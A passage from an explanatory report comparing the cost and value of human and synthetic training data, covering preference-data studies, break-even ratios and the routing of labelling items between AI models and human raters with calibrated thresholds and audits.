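On summaries, human data did not catch up with synthetic data. With $13,000 of human data, Llama reached a win rate of 59%, compared with 72% for the best synthetic version. Small amounts of human data hurt Qwen, which could already summarise fairly well. Its win rate fell from 41% without training to 20% after 230 human pairs, and it took about 6,000 pairs, or $7,800, to recover. The researchers suspect that a small training set disrupts an existing skill before there is enough data to improve it.

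Banerjee and colleagues also tested splitting a $13,000 budget, with 95% to 99% spent on human pairs and the rest on synthetic ones. Synthetic pairs were so much cheaper that, with 95% spent on human pairs, the remaining 5% bought nearly seven synthetic pairs for every human one. No mixture beat the better single source on average, and Llama's summaries did worse with every mixture than with either source alone. The comparison slightly favours pure synthetic data, since its score is the best from several budgets.

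Training on one human dataset, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), lowered all three models' win rates below their untrained levels. SHP infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and those votes reward humour and visibility as well as helpfulness. Restricting the data to suitable forums and to comments with clear vote differences did not fix the problem. A developer who buys or downloads "human preference data" needs to know whether people were given a rating task and, if so, what it was.

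These results apply to models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the synthetic data came from a generator of the same size. A stronger generator might raise the best performance synthetic data can achieve. The win rates depend on an LLM judge. Two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task, and the judge's choices matched each researcher's between 66% and 78% of the time. The two researchers agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons but only 60% of the summary comparisons.

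The result for summaries is also less certain because the researchers told the judge to treat excessive length and stray commentary as close to disqualifying. Models trained on synthetic summaries wrote 92 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, while those trained on human data wrote 213. The instructions may therefore explain some of the gap in the judge's verdicts.

The conclusions held at any assumed human price between $1.00 and $1.60, but these are all crowdworker prices. At $20 per item, as in the accounting example, 10,000 items would cost $200,000. An expert's item may also improve the model much more than a crowdworker's, but this experiment can't show how much more.

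### How much synthetic data a few human examples replace

An older experiment seems to favour human data. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) trained models to decide whether a passage supports a claim and to answer questions about a passage. They used eight human-made datasets and had GPT-3.5 write a synthetic counterpart for each item from the same passage. They then varied the share of synthetic items in the training set while keeping the total number of items fixed.

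Replacing up to 90% of the human items with synthetic ones did little damage on almost all the datasets, but replacing the last 10% made the models considerably worse. In sets of 5,000 items, including 125 human ones gave reliably better results than using only synthetic data.

Ashok and May then asked how many extra synthetic items would have the same effect as 200 human ones. They first trained models on synthetic sets of different sizes and fitted a curve to the scores:

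y = a₀ + a₁ log(x)

Here y is the model's score, x is the number of synthetic items, and a₀ and a₁ are constants estimated from the results. Every doubling of the data adds the same number of points, so each further point takes more data than the last. If adding human items raises the score to y*, a purely synthetic set would need exp((y* − a₀)/a₁) items to reach the same score.

Suppose the curve is y = 40 + 4 log(x), where y is the score, x is the number of synthetic items and log is the natural logarithm. With 5,000 synthetic items, the score is about 74. If adding 200 human items raises it to 76, matching that gain would take about 3,100 more synthetic items. If adding them raises it to 80, matching the gain would take about 17,000 more. Small errors in the measured score can therefore produce large errors in the estimate of how many synthetic items the human items replace.

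The results varied widely between the four datasets for which they report estimates:

| Dataset | Synthetic items needed to match 200 human ones (median) | Synthetic items per human item |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (claims about Wikipedia text) | 237 | 1.2 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 6,006 | 30 |
| WANLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 16,905 | 85 |
| FairytaleQA (questions about stories) | 36,901 | 185 |

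The last column works as a break-even price. On WANLI, human items are the better buy if each costs less than about 85 times as much as a synthetic item. (Ashok and May give a threshold of 73, but their sentence swaps the two prices.) On FEVER, scores eventually stopped improving with both human and synthetic data. The average for FairytaleQA was 281,951, far above the median, which the researchers take as a sign that synthetic data alone may never reach some levels of performance.

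### Why the two findings differ

Accounting for price resolves much of the conflict. Banerjee and colleagues' human pairs cost about 130 times as much as their synthetic conversations and 67 times as much as their synthetic summaries. At a ratio of 130, synthetic data would be better value on every dataset in the table except FairytaleQA. At 67, human data would also be better value on WANLI. The prices come from different tasks, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that human data can be better per item and still be worse value for money.

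The ratio of human to synthetic cost falls sharply if people have to check the synthetic data. In the accounting example, a hand-written item costs $20 and an accepted draft costs $4.02, a ratio of about 5. At that ratio, human data would look like the better buy on three of the four datasets. This somewhat overstates the case for human data, because checked drafts should be better than the unchecked ones in Ashok and May's experiment.

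The studies also tested the models differently. Ashok and May used human-written test items from the same datasets as the human training items. When they trained on some datasets and tested on another, human data still helped, but the outsized benefit of the first few items disappeared. Those items may have taught the model patterns specific to one dataset, such as how its writers phrase questions. Learning such patterns is valuable mainly when the human examples resemble the inputs the model will receive in use.

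Banerjee and colleagues tested mixtures in which people supplied between 13% and 43% of the pairs, so they also did not test the 2.5% human addition that Ashok and May found so effective. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, 125 human conversation pairs cost $162.50, which would buy about 15,900 synthetic ones. They name small, targeted human additions as a question for future work.

This doesn't explain why their mixtures did worse than a single source, since Ashok and May's models did well with 10% human data. One possible reason is that Ashok and May's two sources had the same format and drew on the same passages, while Banerjee and colleagues' sources taught different styles. On helpfulness, models trained on HelpSteer3 wrote 288 tokens on average and models trained on synthetic data wrote 82. A model trained on both may learn neither style well.

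### Hate speech, small languages and web browsing

Four other 2026 studies test the substitution on different kinds of work. In the TikTok experiment, Hakimi and colleagues trained four small classifiers on each set of labels and scored them with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights hostile and harmless comments equally.

| Classifier | 3,800 human labels | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels |
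|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |

A set 6.5 times as large raised three classifiers' scores by only 0.01 to 0.03 and lowered the fourth's. The extra labels cost about $24, so they were still worth buying for the three that improved. The gap between human labels and the GPT-5.2 set was larger, at roughly equal cost. The researchers calculated that $44 paid for 530 human labels on comments the classifier had selected as most informative. With the $28 GPT-5.2 set, three classifiers scored 0.048 to 0.068 higher and german-bert scored about the same.

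The gains from synthetic data levelled off sooner when the model had to write the examples as well as label them. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, prompted with ten human examples, to write training examples in 11 languages, including Welsh, Telugu and Swahili. They then trained a much smaller model on these examples to classify sentiment, topics and users' requests.

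Up to about 100 examples, human and synthetic data worked about equally well. After that, models trained on human data kept improving while those trained on synthetic data stagnated. At 400 examples the gap was up to 10 percentage points in languages with little or moderate online text, and up to 5 points in English and German. The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of variety in the synthetic examples, which they had not instructed the model to diversify. Training on human data also failed less often.

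Even so, synthetic data was useful where no human data existed. With 50 synthetic examples, the small models were on average more accurate than the large model that wrote the examples. But 400 human labels would cost only about $33 at the TikTok study's price of 8.3 cents per label. A developer who can find the speakers has little reason to accept a 10-point loss to save $33, so availability matters more than price here.

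Synthetic data produced better results than human data for web browsing, even with the same number of examples. Gupta and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, trained a model to operate websites from screenshots. Each training example was a trajectory, the full sequence of steps taken to complete a task. People recorded some trajectories, and AI agents produced others by reading a text outline of each page.

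The researchers collected 2,700 synthetic and 2,700 human trajectories for the same tasks. On WebVoyager, a test on live websites, the model trained on synthetic trajectories completed 53.0% of tasks and the one trained on human trajectories completed 35.4%. On a harder test, Online-Mind2Web, the figures were 16.8% and 9.0%. The researchers suggest that human trajectories are confusing to imitate because people explore unfamiliar sites and take detours. In the full dataset, human trajectories averaged 20.8 steps and those from the main agent averaged 11.4. The agent could also see the structure of a page, while people saw only its appearance.

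Part of the advantage on WebVoyager may come from data selection, because the researchers used that test's own LLM judge to discard failed synthetic trajectories. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the ranking was the same on Online-Mind2Web, which used a different judge.

Larger training sets again helped little. A model trained on 106,000 synthetic trajectories completed 67.8% of WebVoyager tasks. Adding 28,000 human trajectories raised this to 68.5% but lowered the Online-Mind2Web score from 22.0% to 21.4%. With a tenth of the full training mixture, the model reached 63.2% on WebVoyager. The researchers think the model struggled to learn from both people and agents because they browse so differently. Mixtures of preference data were similarly disappointing.

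Images can give the reverse result. In *When Does Synthetic Pose Data Help?*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to locate people's joints in photographs. On a scale from 0 to 1, training on real photographs gave a score of 0.746, training on generated images 0.449, and training on both 0.761. The researchers trained each model only once, so the small gain from mixing could be chance. The drop without real photographs is too large to dismiss, though some of it is probably because they had over three times as many photographs as generated images.

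In these studies, whether human or synthetic data is better per item seems to depend on what the generator had to work with. The web agents could read the structure of each page and discard failed attempts, while the Llama model that wrote Welsh examples had ten samples and the Welsh it had learned in training. Once a generator begins to repeat itself, buying more of its output adds little. Training successive models on their own output can also make them worse, a problem known as model collapse.

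### Falling model prices and the cost of checking

Models are rapidly getting cheaper. In *The plunging price of thought*, a September report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. Tabarrok (2026) repeats one of the report's examples in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. Scoring 75% on a test of difficult science questions cost about $0.30 per question in January 2025 and $0.0004 in mid-2026.

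Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, but finds that the best models are becoming more expensive to run. It also cites work in which the yearly fall was 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another, so the cost of a developer's own task may not fall at the average rate.

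For synthetic data that nobody checks by hand, a 13-fold fall in price would raise Banerjee and colleagues' price ratio for conversations from about 130 to nearly 1,700 within a year, far above every break-even figure in Ashok and May's table. But Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic results had already levelled off once spending reached a few hundred dollars. Cheaper data would let a developer reach that level for less, but going beyond it would require a better generator, better selection or a different source.

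When an expert checks every draft, the same fall in price barely lowers the cost of an accepted item. In the accounting example, making the draft 13 times cheaper lowers that cost from $4.02 to $4.00. At the original draft price, cutting the check from two minutes to one would lower it to $2.02. Raising the acceptance rate from 50% to 80% instead would lower it to $2.51.

Falling prices can still help indirectly, because the developer can spend the same money on a better model whose drafts pass more often. They also help directly when drafts are expensive. If an AI agent uses $5 of computing on each attempt at a long task, and the check still takes two minutes, an accepted item costs $14 at 50% acceptance. After a 13-fold fall in the price of computing, the same item costs $4.77, of which $4 is for the expert's time.

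Long tasks usually take longer than two minutes to check, however. If an expert needs an hour to check a financial model and the workbook behind it, each accepted draft costs at least $120 at 50% acceptance, even if generating the drafts costs nothing. Before comparing the prices of AI models, a developer should therefore have a few experts check a sample of drafts, time them and count how many drafts they accept.

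## Item-by-item routing between models and people

A batch's average acceptance rate can hide large differences between items. A model that mislabels 8% of a batch may be nearly perfect on most of it and unreliable on the rest. A developer who can tell the two parts apart can leave the easy items to the model and pay people to label only the others.

### The deferral rule

Suppose the model labels an item wrongly with probability p, and a person does so with probability q. An undetected error costs L. The model's label costs c, the person's label costs h, and waiting for the person costs d. The expected costs are:

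model's label: c + pL

person's label: h + d + qL

The person is the better choice when h + d + qL is less than c + pL. Rearranging gives the deferral rule:

(p − q)L > h − c + d

The left side is the expected saving from avoided errors, and the right side is the extra cost of using a person.

In Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, a preference pair cost $1.30 from people and about $0.01 from a model. If an error costs $20, raters are wrong 5% of the time and delay costs nothing, a person should label the item when (p − 0.05) × $20 > $1.29, where p is the model's chance of being wrong. This is true when p is above about 11%.

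Now take 10,000 such items. The model is wrong on 2% of the 8,000 easy ones and on 30% of the 2,000 hard ones.

| Policy | Labelling cost | Wrong labels | Total cost, with errors at $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model labels everything | $100 | 760 | $15,300 |
| People label everything | $13,000 | 500 | $23,000 |
| The model labels everything and people relabel the hard items | $2,700 | 260 | $7,900 |

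Routing leaves fewer errors than using people alone, because on easy items the raters make more mistakes than the model does.

L is usually the hardest number to estimate, and it can change the threshold a lot. If an error costs $200, people should take every item on which p is above 5.6%, but if it costs $2, they should take only those above 69.5%. The threshold stays above q however large L is, because a person who is no more accurate than the model adds expense without reducing errors.

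Developers often can't estimate p for an item until the model has labeled it. By then the developer has paid c whichever label it keeps, so the right side of the rule becomes h + d. In this example the threshold rises only from 11.45% to 11.5%, but the difference matters when an AI agent uses several dollars of computing on each attempt.

A developer with a fixed number of expert hours can rank the items by (p − q)L and work down the list until the hours run out.

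### From rejection to deferral

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow with deriving the best policy in 1957 for two cases, one with a fixed cost for each rejected item and one with a cap on the share of items rejected. With a fixed cost, the classifier declines to label an item when the expected loss from labelling it is higher than the cost of rejecting it (*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, 2021). This "reject option" does not account for how well anyone handles the item afterwards.

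Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, also accounted for the accuracy of the person who receives the item, and called this learning to defer. They proved that rejection is the special case in which the person's loss is the same on every item. In their example, a model that is unsure about melanomas that lack pigment should still keep those cases if the doctor is even worse at recognising them.

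*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states Chow's rule for this setting, under which the model should defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of calling the expert. If every error has the same cost L, this is the deferral rule above. The paper focuses on cases where the model is fixed and only the routing can change, as is usual for a developer who labels data with someone else's model.

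The choice need not be between one model and one person. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) gives the general form, which is to pick the source with the lowest expected loss plus fee. Here is how that works for a single hard item with invented prices and error rates:

| Source | Price | Chance of error | Expected cost if an error costs $20 | Expected cost if an error costs $500 |
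|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick model | $0.01 | 30% | $6.01 | $150.01 |
| Slower model | $0.20 | 12% | $2.60 | $60.20 |
| Crowdworker | $1.30 | 15% | $4.30 | $76.30 |
| Expert | $20.00 | 2% | $20.40 | $30.00 |

The slower model is best when an error costs $20, and the expert is best when it costs $500. The crowdworker is not the best choice in either case, but a developer who compared only the quick model and the crowdworker would pick the crowdworker both times. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* applies this kind of escalation during training. A small, fast model scores most responses and passes the uncertain ones to a stronger LLM judge, with no person involved.

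### Estimating the chance that the model is wrong

The rule needs a value of p for each item, and developers have four common ways to get a score they can convert into p.

A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a method for routing items between two models and people, calculates an uncertainty score by averaging these probabilities over the whole answer and subtracting the result from 1. The score takes almost no extra computation, but some commercial models do not provide token probabilities. Averaging can also hide low confidence in an important token. If a model gives 199 tokens of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.99 but the decisive digit only 0.4, the uncertainty score is about 0.013, so the answer looks very safe.

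Another way, which works with any model, is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. Zeng and colleagues asked ten times per item and averaged the replies, but the results were less stable than with token probabilities. On a set of coding problems, stated confidence saved 71% on average, compared with 86% for token probabilities, and its savings varied far more from run to run.

Repeated sampling runs the model several times on the same item and measures how often its answers differ. This multiplies the cost of labelling (Banerjee and colleagues used 32 votes per pair), so a developer might use it only for items near the threshold. It also misses any mistake the model makes every time.

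Disagreement between models can reveal some of those mistakes. On Nakamura and colleagues' political texts, models also tended to disagree where people did. Models with similar training may still make the same mistake.

None of these scores is p, so the developer converts each one using the model's error rate on calibration-set items with similar scores. If the model mislabelled 30 of the 200 items that scored between 0.1 and 0.2, p is about 0.15 for new items in that range. The conversion may need to differ by type of item. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

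Even an imperfect score is useful for deciding which items people should look at first. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark on coordination between people and AI controllers, compared two ways of choosing records for human labelling. A classifier trained on the most uncertain records needed 300 labels to reach a given quality, while one trained on randomly chosen records needed 400. The gap closed as both classifiers were given more data.

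### One threshold and a limit on errors

A developer could skip the calibration set and send people every item for which the model's stated uncertainty is at least 10%. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) tested this rule in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* on three text-labelling tasks, using GPT-4o's stated confidence. They compared it with a threshold chosen from a labelled sample to keep the finished dataset's error rate at or below 5% with 95% probability.

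| Task | Errors and labels saved, 10% cut-off | Errors and labels saved, 5% cut-off | Errors and labels saved, calibrated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning of articles | 3.0%, 18% | 1.1%, 8% | 4.1%, 14% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 10.1%, 63% | 0.8%, 25% | 4.6%, 28% |
| Misinformation | 7.1%, 50% | 0.1%, 3% | 3.8%, 18% |

"Labels saved" is the share of items that needed no expert. For the calibrated threshold, the error is the level that 95% of 1,000 repetitions stayed within. The 10% cut-off missed the target on two tasks. The 5% cut-off met it on every task but used far more expert labels than it needed to on misinformation. On political leaning, the 10% cut-off did better than the calibrated threshold, but a developer can't know that in advance without labels. The calibrated method gives up some savings to be safe.

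The savings also depend on how well the confidence scores predict the model's errors. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model is always wrong but confident on one group of items and always right but unsure on another. A single threshold would then send people the items the model gets right and keep its wrong answers. When they adjusted GPT-4o's confidence separately for five groups of news outlets, sorted by political leaning, the saving on the first task rose from about 14% to 17%.

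Adding another model helped much more. On the same task, GPT-4o alone saved 14% of expert labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%. A router that learned which of them to use for each article, and estimated its own uncertainty, saved 42%. A router has to consider uncertainty as well as accuracy when it picks a model. If a model were always right but always had a high uncertainty score, it would save no labels, because the threshold would send all its answers to people.

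### HyPAC's two thresholds

HyPAC extends this to three sources: a quick model, a slower model that writes out its reasoning before answering, and people. Each item gets one uncertainty score, U, and two thresholds, u₁ and u₂, determine which source labels it. The quick model labels items with U up to u₁, the slower model labels those between u₁ and u₂, and people label those above u₂.

The developer sets ε, the highest acceptable error rate, and α, the acceptable risk of exceeding it. The procedure then has six steps:

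1. Draw m items at random as the calibration set, run both models on all of them and compute U for each.
2. Have people label each of these items with probability π, which was 0.9 in the experiments.
3. For every candidate pair of thresholds, work out which source would have labelled each item and estimate the error rate as R̂ = (1/m) Σ (Zᵢ/π)ℓᵢ. Zᵢ is 1 if a person labelled item i and 0 if not. ℓᵢ is 1 if the chosen source's label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Dividing by π is a form of importance weighting, which makes up for the items that nobody labelled.
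4. Add a margin for an unrepresentative sample. The upper confidence bound is R̂ + zσ̂/√m, where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the weighted errors and z is 1.645 if α is 5%.
5. Discard every pair whose bound is above ε. Of the pairs that remain, choose the one with the lowest average cost on the calibration set.
6. Use the chosen thresholds on all the other items.

Suppose the calibration set has 300 items, people label 270 of them, and ε and α are both 5%. With one pair of thresholds, the models would have mislabelled eight of the 270. The estimated error rate is 3.0% and the bound is 4.7%, so the pair passes because the bound is below 5%. With a slightly cheaper pair, the models would have mislabelled nine, which raises the estimate to 3.3% and the bound to 5.1%, so that pair fails. Zeng and colleagues compared HyPAC with a simpler method that requires only the estimate to be below the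 target. On three benchmarks, the simpler method's error rate on new items exceeded the target.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, the true error rate on new items is no higher than ε. This probability is over the random draw of the calibration set. The guarantee does not mean that each label is 95% likely to be right, or that the error rate for every type of item stays within ε.

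The guarantee has several conditions, although Zeng and colleagues describe it as free of assumptions about the data or the models. The calibration items and the new items must come from the same source, and the models must not change. Their proof also requires the slower model to be at least as accurate as the faster one at every level of uncertainty, which a higher average score doesn't establish.

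The bound in step 4 is an approximation that works best on large samples. For eight errors among 270 items, an exact calculation gives a limit of about 5.3% instead of 4.7%, so the pair that passed would have failed. In the experiments, the error rate at the 95% level occasionally exceeded the target with this bound. Zeng and colleagues also tested bounds that hold for samples of any size. The best of these, which relies on a betting argument, is the better choice for a developer who needs the guarantee to hold strictly.

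Searching over pairs of thresholds also raises the risk that an unsafe pair passes by luck. With a single threshold, a developer can start from the safest value and stop at the first one that fails. This does not work for pairs, which have no single order from safe to risky, and choosing the cheapest of many pairs gives an unsafe one several chances to pass. The procedure in the proof starts with the riskiest pair and stops at the first that passes, which does not remove this problem. A developer could remove it by labelling a small fresh sample and testing only the chosen pair on it.

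### The 78.51% saving and its conditions

The best-known result is on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, where HyPAC used two small Qwen3 models and cut the cost of labelling by 78.51% compared with using only people, at an average error rate of 4.00%. On the other four tests, it saved between 46% and 86%, with an average error below 5% on each.

| Test | HyPAC | Quick model and people | Slower model and people |
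|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 78.5% | 70.9% | 67.2% |
| MATH-L5 (harder mathematics) | 72.6% | 63.0% | 43.5% |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 86.5% | 62.1% | 75.3% |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 49.4% | 49.0% | 40.7% |
| Zebra-Logic (logic puzzles) | 46.1% | 43.8% | 45.4% |

The third source added almost nothing on general knowledge, where the two models' accuracy differs by less than two percentage points.

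The saving on MATH-500 covers only the 200 test problems and leaves out the roughly 270 human labels used to set the thresholds. Counting those labels, the saving on all 500 problems would be at most about 36%. The calibration labels matter less in a bigger project. With the same calibration set and 10,000 problems, the saving would be about 76%.

The price of a human label is also artificial. Zeng and colleagues set it at 32,768 tokens, the maximum length of a model's answer. At the prices they used elsewhere for a larger pair of models, that many tokens cost about 0.2 yuan, or three US cents. Real experts cost far more, so the models would account for a smaller share of the total cost, and the saving on the test problems would be somewhat larger.

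These were also easy conditions for routing. The quick model alone solved 91.8% of the problems and the slower one 96.0%, so on average the slower model would have met the 5% error target without human help. HyPAC still sent some problems to people because a few hundred calibration items are too few to show with enough confidence that a model with a 4% error rate meets the target. A developer with a strong model may gain more from a larger calibration set than from better routing.

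### Escalating partway through the reasoning

HyPAC makes one routing decision per item. LLM judges often write out their reasoning before giving a label, and signs of trouble may appear early in that reasoning. *Trace-Aware Routing for Cost-Effective Human–AI Collaborative Labeling* (ICML 2026) uses the reasoning to decide when to call a person. It targets tasks such as judging whether a generated image matches its prompt, where models make systematic mistakes on fine details.

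At each step of the judge's reasoning, a scoring model estimates how likely the judge and a person are to disagree, and the router looks for the earliest point at which human review is needed. Because human labels are capped, only the items with the highest risk of disagreement go to human review. Reviewing too early takes up people's time on items the judge would have got right, and waiting too long wastes computation. With the same human budget, the method labelled items more accurately than the alternatives tested.

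Stopping the model halfway saves little on short labels. If a judgement costs one cent, it saves half a cent, compared with $1.30 for the person. The saving could be substantial for an agent that spends $5 on each attempt. For ordinary labelling, the main benefit is the extra evidence about p, but its quality depends on the model's reasoning. A fluent justification for a wrong answer gives the router little useful evidence.

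*TRIM*, by Kapoor, Gupta and colleagues, suggests that routing individual steps can be worthwhile. A small model solves mathematical problems and passes only the critical steps to a larger one, since a single wrong step can ruin a solution. The simplest version, which calls the larger model whenever a step's score falls below a fixed threshold, was five times as cost-efficient as methods that route whole questions. Passing a single step to a person would cost more, because they would first have to read everything before it.

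### Spending human labels on different groups

The deferral rule weights every error equally. This suits preference data poorly if a model predicts some people's preferences much less accurately than others', because a policy that minimises total errors may represent the same people badly each time. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) address this in *Who Should We Listen to More?* with welfare-aware preference acquisition, a method for deciding whose preferences to ask about when the budget covers only some of them.

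The method starts with a set of user profiles and pairs of responses. For each profile and pair, a model predicts b, the probability that this user prefers the first response. Three other models make their own predictions, and r is their average. If r is right, the expected squared error of the first model's prediction is:

s = r(1 − b)² + (1 − r)b²

If the first model and the others all give a probability of 50%, s is 0.25. If the first model gives 10% and the others average 90%, s is 0.73. The method therefore prioritizes a confident prediction that other models contradict. A router that uses only the first model's uncertainty would skip that prediction.

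It then weights each possible question by who would benefit. The gain from asking is roughly proportional to:

s × w × (A + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Here w is the weight the developer gives a user, and A estimates how accurately the data already represents that user's preferences. The parameter ρ controls how much extra weight poorly represented users get. At ρ = 1 they get none. At ρ = −5, a user with an A of 0.77 counts for about 1.8 times as much as one with an A of 0.90. The method updates A after each selection, so a user's priority falls as the data represents them better.

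Training on true labels for 20% of the comparisons and model predictions for the rest closed 75–86% of the gap in average accuracy between training on predictions alone and training on true labels alone. When the comparisons to receive true labels were chosen by the first model's uncertainty, with the same weights for users, training closed only 40–49% of the gap.

Doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of users, without extra help for badly represented ones, sent more than a third of the questions to that tenth. Its labels became 9 to 10 percentage points more accurate on the study's measure, but accuracy fell both on average across all users and for the worst-represented users. Setting ρ to −5 reduced those losses but also reduced the favoured group's gain.

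There is much less evidence that the weights change the model trained on the data. Across four settings of the weights, each measure of accuracy for the users in the training data varied by at most 0.13 percentage points. Most of the benefit in training therefore seems to come from finding wrong predictions, and the choice of groups mattered little. The training experiments also used synthetic preferences attached to written profiles, and the researchers revealed existing labels instead of asking real people. A developer could adopt the selection method now, but would need a trial with real people before claiming that it serves a particular group better.

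### Confident errors and random audits

A router leaves an item with the model whenever the uncertainty score is low, even if the model is confidently wrong. HyPAC's error limit counts these mistakes, because the calibration set includes confident answers, but it applies only to the average error rate. Suppose a tenth of the items are in a dialect that the model mislabels 30% of the time, and it mislabels 2% of the rest. The overall error rate is 4.8%, so the batch meets a 5% target despite the much higher error rate on the dialect.

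Calibrating separately for each important group can expose this, and a second model's disagreement can flag some individual errors. Neither will find a problem that the developer hasn't thought of and that both models share. The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the items that the model kept, without seeing its answers.

If an audit of 300 items finds no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate among the kept items is below 1%. If it finds six, the best estimate is 2% and the upper limit is about 3.9%. At $1.30 per label, the audit costs $390. Small groups need extra audit items because a random sample of 300 might include only a few from each.

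The labels people produce through routing can't replace an audit, because they cover only the hard items. In the earlier batch of 10,000, the model was wrong on 30% of the items people relabelled but on only 7.6% overall. *Collaborative Adaptive Labeling with Imperfect Labelers and Selective Expert Escalation* develops a statistical correction for such data. The basic idea is the same as importance weighting in HyPAC. If people label every hard item and a random 5% of the items where the model's label was kept, each item in that 5% sample should count 20 times when the developer estimates the model's overall accuracy.

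### Data unlike the calibration set

Thresholds set on last month's customer questions may fail on this month's. HyPAC offers no guarantee in that case, but Zeng and colleagues tested a similar change with images. They set the thresholds on ordinary images and applied them to images with brightness altered at five levels of severity. The error rate stayed between 4.1% and 4.5%, within the 5% target, while the saving fell from 41% to 21%.

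This failure was mild. The drop in savings suggests that the models became less confident as the images got harder, so more images went to people. It is more dangerous when a model stays confident on unfamiliar data, such as questions about a tax rule that changed after its training. Soen and colleagues note that simple confidence scores can fail on shifted data, and also when the experts are specialists, because the model's uncertainty is then a poor guide to who would do better.

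Zeng and colleagues recommend drawing the calibration set at random from the unlabelled items the developer is about to process. That works for a fixed batch. For a continuing stream, the developer can audit a small sample every week and track the distribution of uncertainty scores and the share of items going to people. A sudden change in either is a reason to recalibrate. If both stay the same but the error rate in the audits rises, the model is probably making high-confidence errors on a new kind of item, and people should label the affected items until new thresholds are ready.

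### Raters' mistakes in the reference labels

HyPAC and the single-threshold method both treat a person's label as correct. If the raters were wrong on 5% of items, spread evenly, and the model were never wrong, the model would appear to have a 5% error rate on the calibration set. With 300 calibration items and a 5% target, HyPAC would then have to send about a third of the items to people, whose labels would be less accurate than the model's.

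The reported error rate also leaves out mistakes in the human-labeled part of the dataset. If people label 20% of the items and get 5% of those wrong, their mistakes add one percentage point to the error rate of the whole dataset.

Developers therefore need an estimate of q. They can have several qualified people label part of the calibration set independently, then ask a more trusted expert to settle disagreements. If most disagreements come from vague instructions, the codebook needs revising before anyone sets a threshold. The settled labels show how often a single rater is wrong and are a better standard for judging the model. This costs more per item but is usually worth the money, because any mistake in the calibration set affects every item the router handles. *PLACO* (2026) goes further by modelling human errors directly and choosing a cost-effective group of people for each item,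 which also requires knowing how individual raters perform.

### Tasks on which people no longer beat the model

When a person's chance of labeling an item correctly (p) is lower than the model's (q), sending the item to a person makes the data both more expensive and less accurate. A router that uses only uncertainty will still send it. It may even send people the items where they help least, because items that are hard for the model are often hard for a tired rater too.

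*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) gives the condition such a router lacks, which is to overrule the model only if the model's expected error is higher than the expert's. To apply this, the developer needs q for each type of item instead of one average, and must measure both the raters and the model against the settled labels. Those measurements also cost money, and *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) counts the cost of querying experts to train a router as part of the budget.

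Suppose a model mislabels an estimated 15% of a difficult class of items, while ordinary raters mislabel 20% and specialists 4%. Replacing the model's labels with those of ordinary raters would add errors, so it isn't worth doing even for free. The developer can pay specialists if errors would do enough harm to justify the expense, check the answers with a program, or keep the model's labels and accept the risk. If nobody is more accurate than the model and errors would do serious harm, it may be best to leave the items out of the dataset.

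People may still be useful when the model is more accurate on average. A few independent raters together can make fewer errors than one, and a rater who is less accurate than the model can still help find its mistakes if the rater makes different ones. The developer should then compare the model alone with the combined judgement, because q describes only a single rater.

### Recalibration after a model change

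Routing can fail even when a new version of a model is more accurate, because a score of 0.1 may no longer indicate the same likelihood of error. HyPAC's guarantee applies only to the models used in calibration. A developer who uses a model through an online service should therefore keep the same version where possible and treat every update, including a change to the prompt, as a new model.

Recalibrating for a new model is often cheap because the human labels already exist. Running the model on 300 old calibration items costs about $3 at one cent each, whereas new human labels would cost $390. The old items work only if they still resemble the current work and the new model has not trained on them. Repeatedly choosing thresholds on the same items also makes the results look better than they are, so each update should replace some old items with newly labeled ones.

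*TRACER* (Rida, 2026) trains a small, conventional classifier on a large model's past answers and lets it take over part of the work only after its agreement with the large model meets a set standard. A developer can introduce a new model version the same way, by running it alongside the old one and switching only when it meets the standard. For labelling, the standard should be agreement with trusted human labels, because a new model that closely matches the old one will repeat the old one's errors.

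## How mixed pipelines generate, filter and check synthetic data

A routing rule determines who labels existing items, but a mixed pipeline often has to produce the items too. Models write many more drafts than the project needs, and later stages remove the bad ones. People do most of their work at the start and end of the pipeline.

### From human seeds to a finished batch

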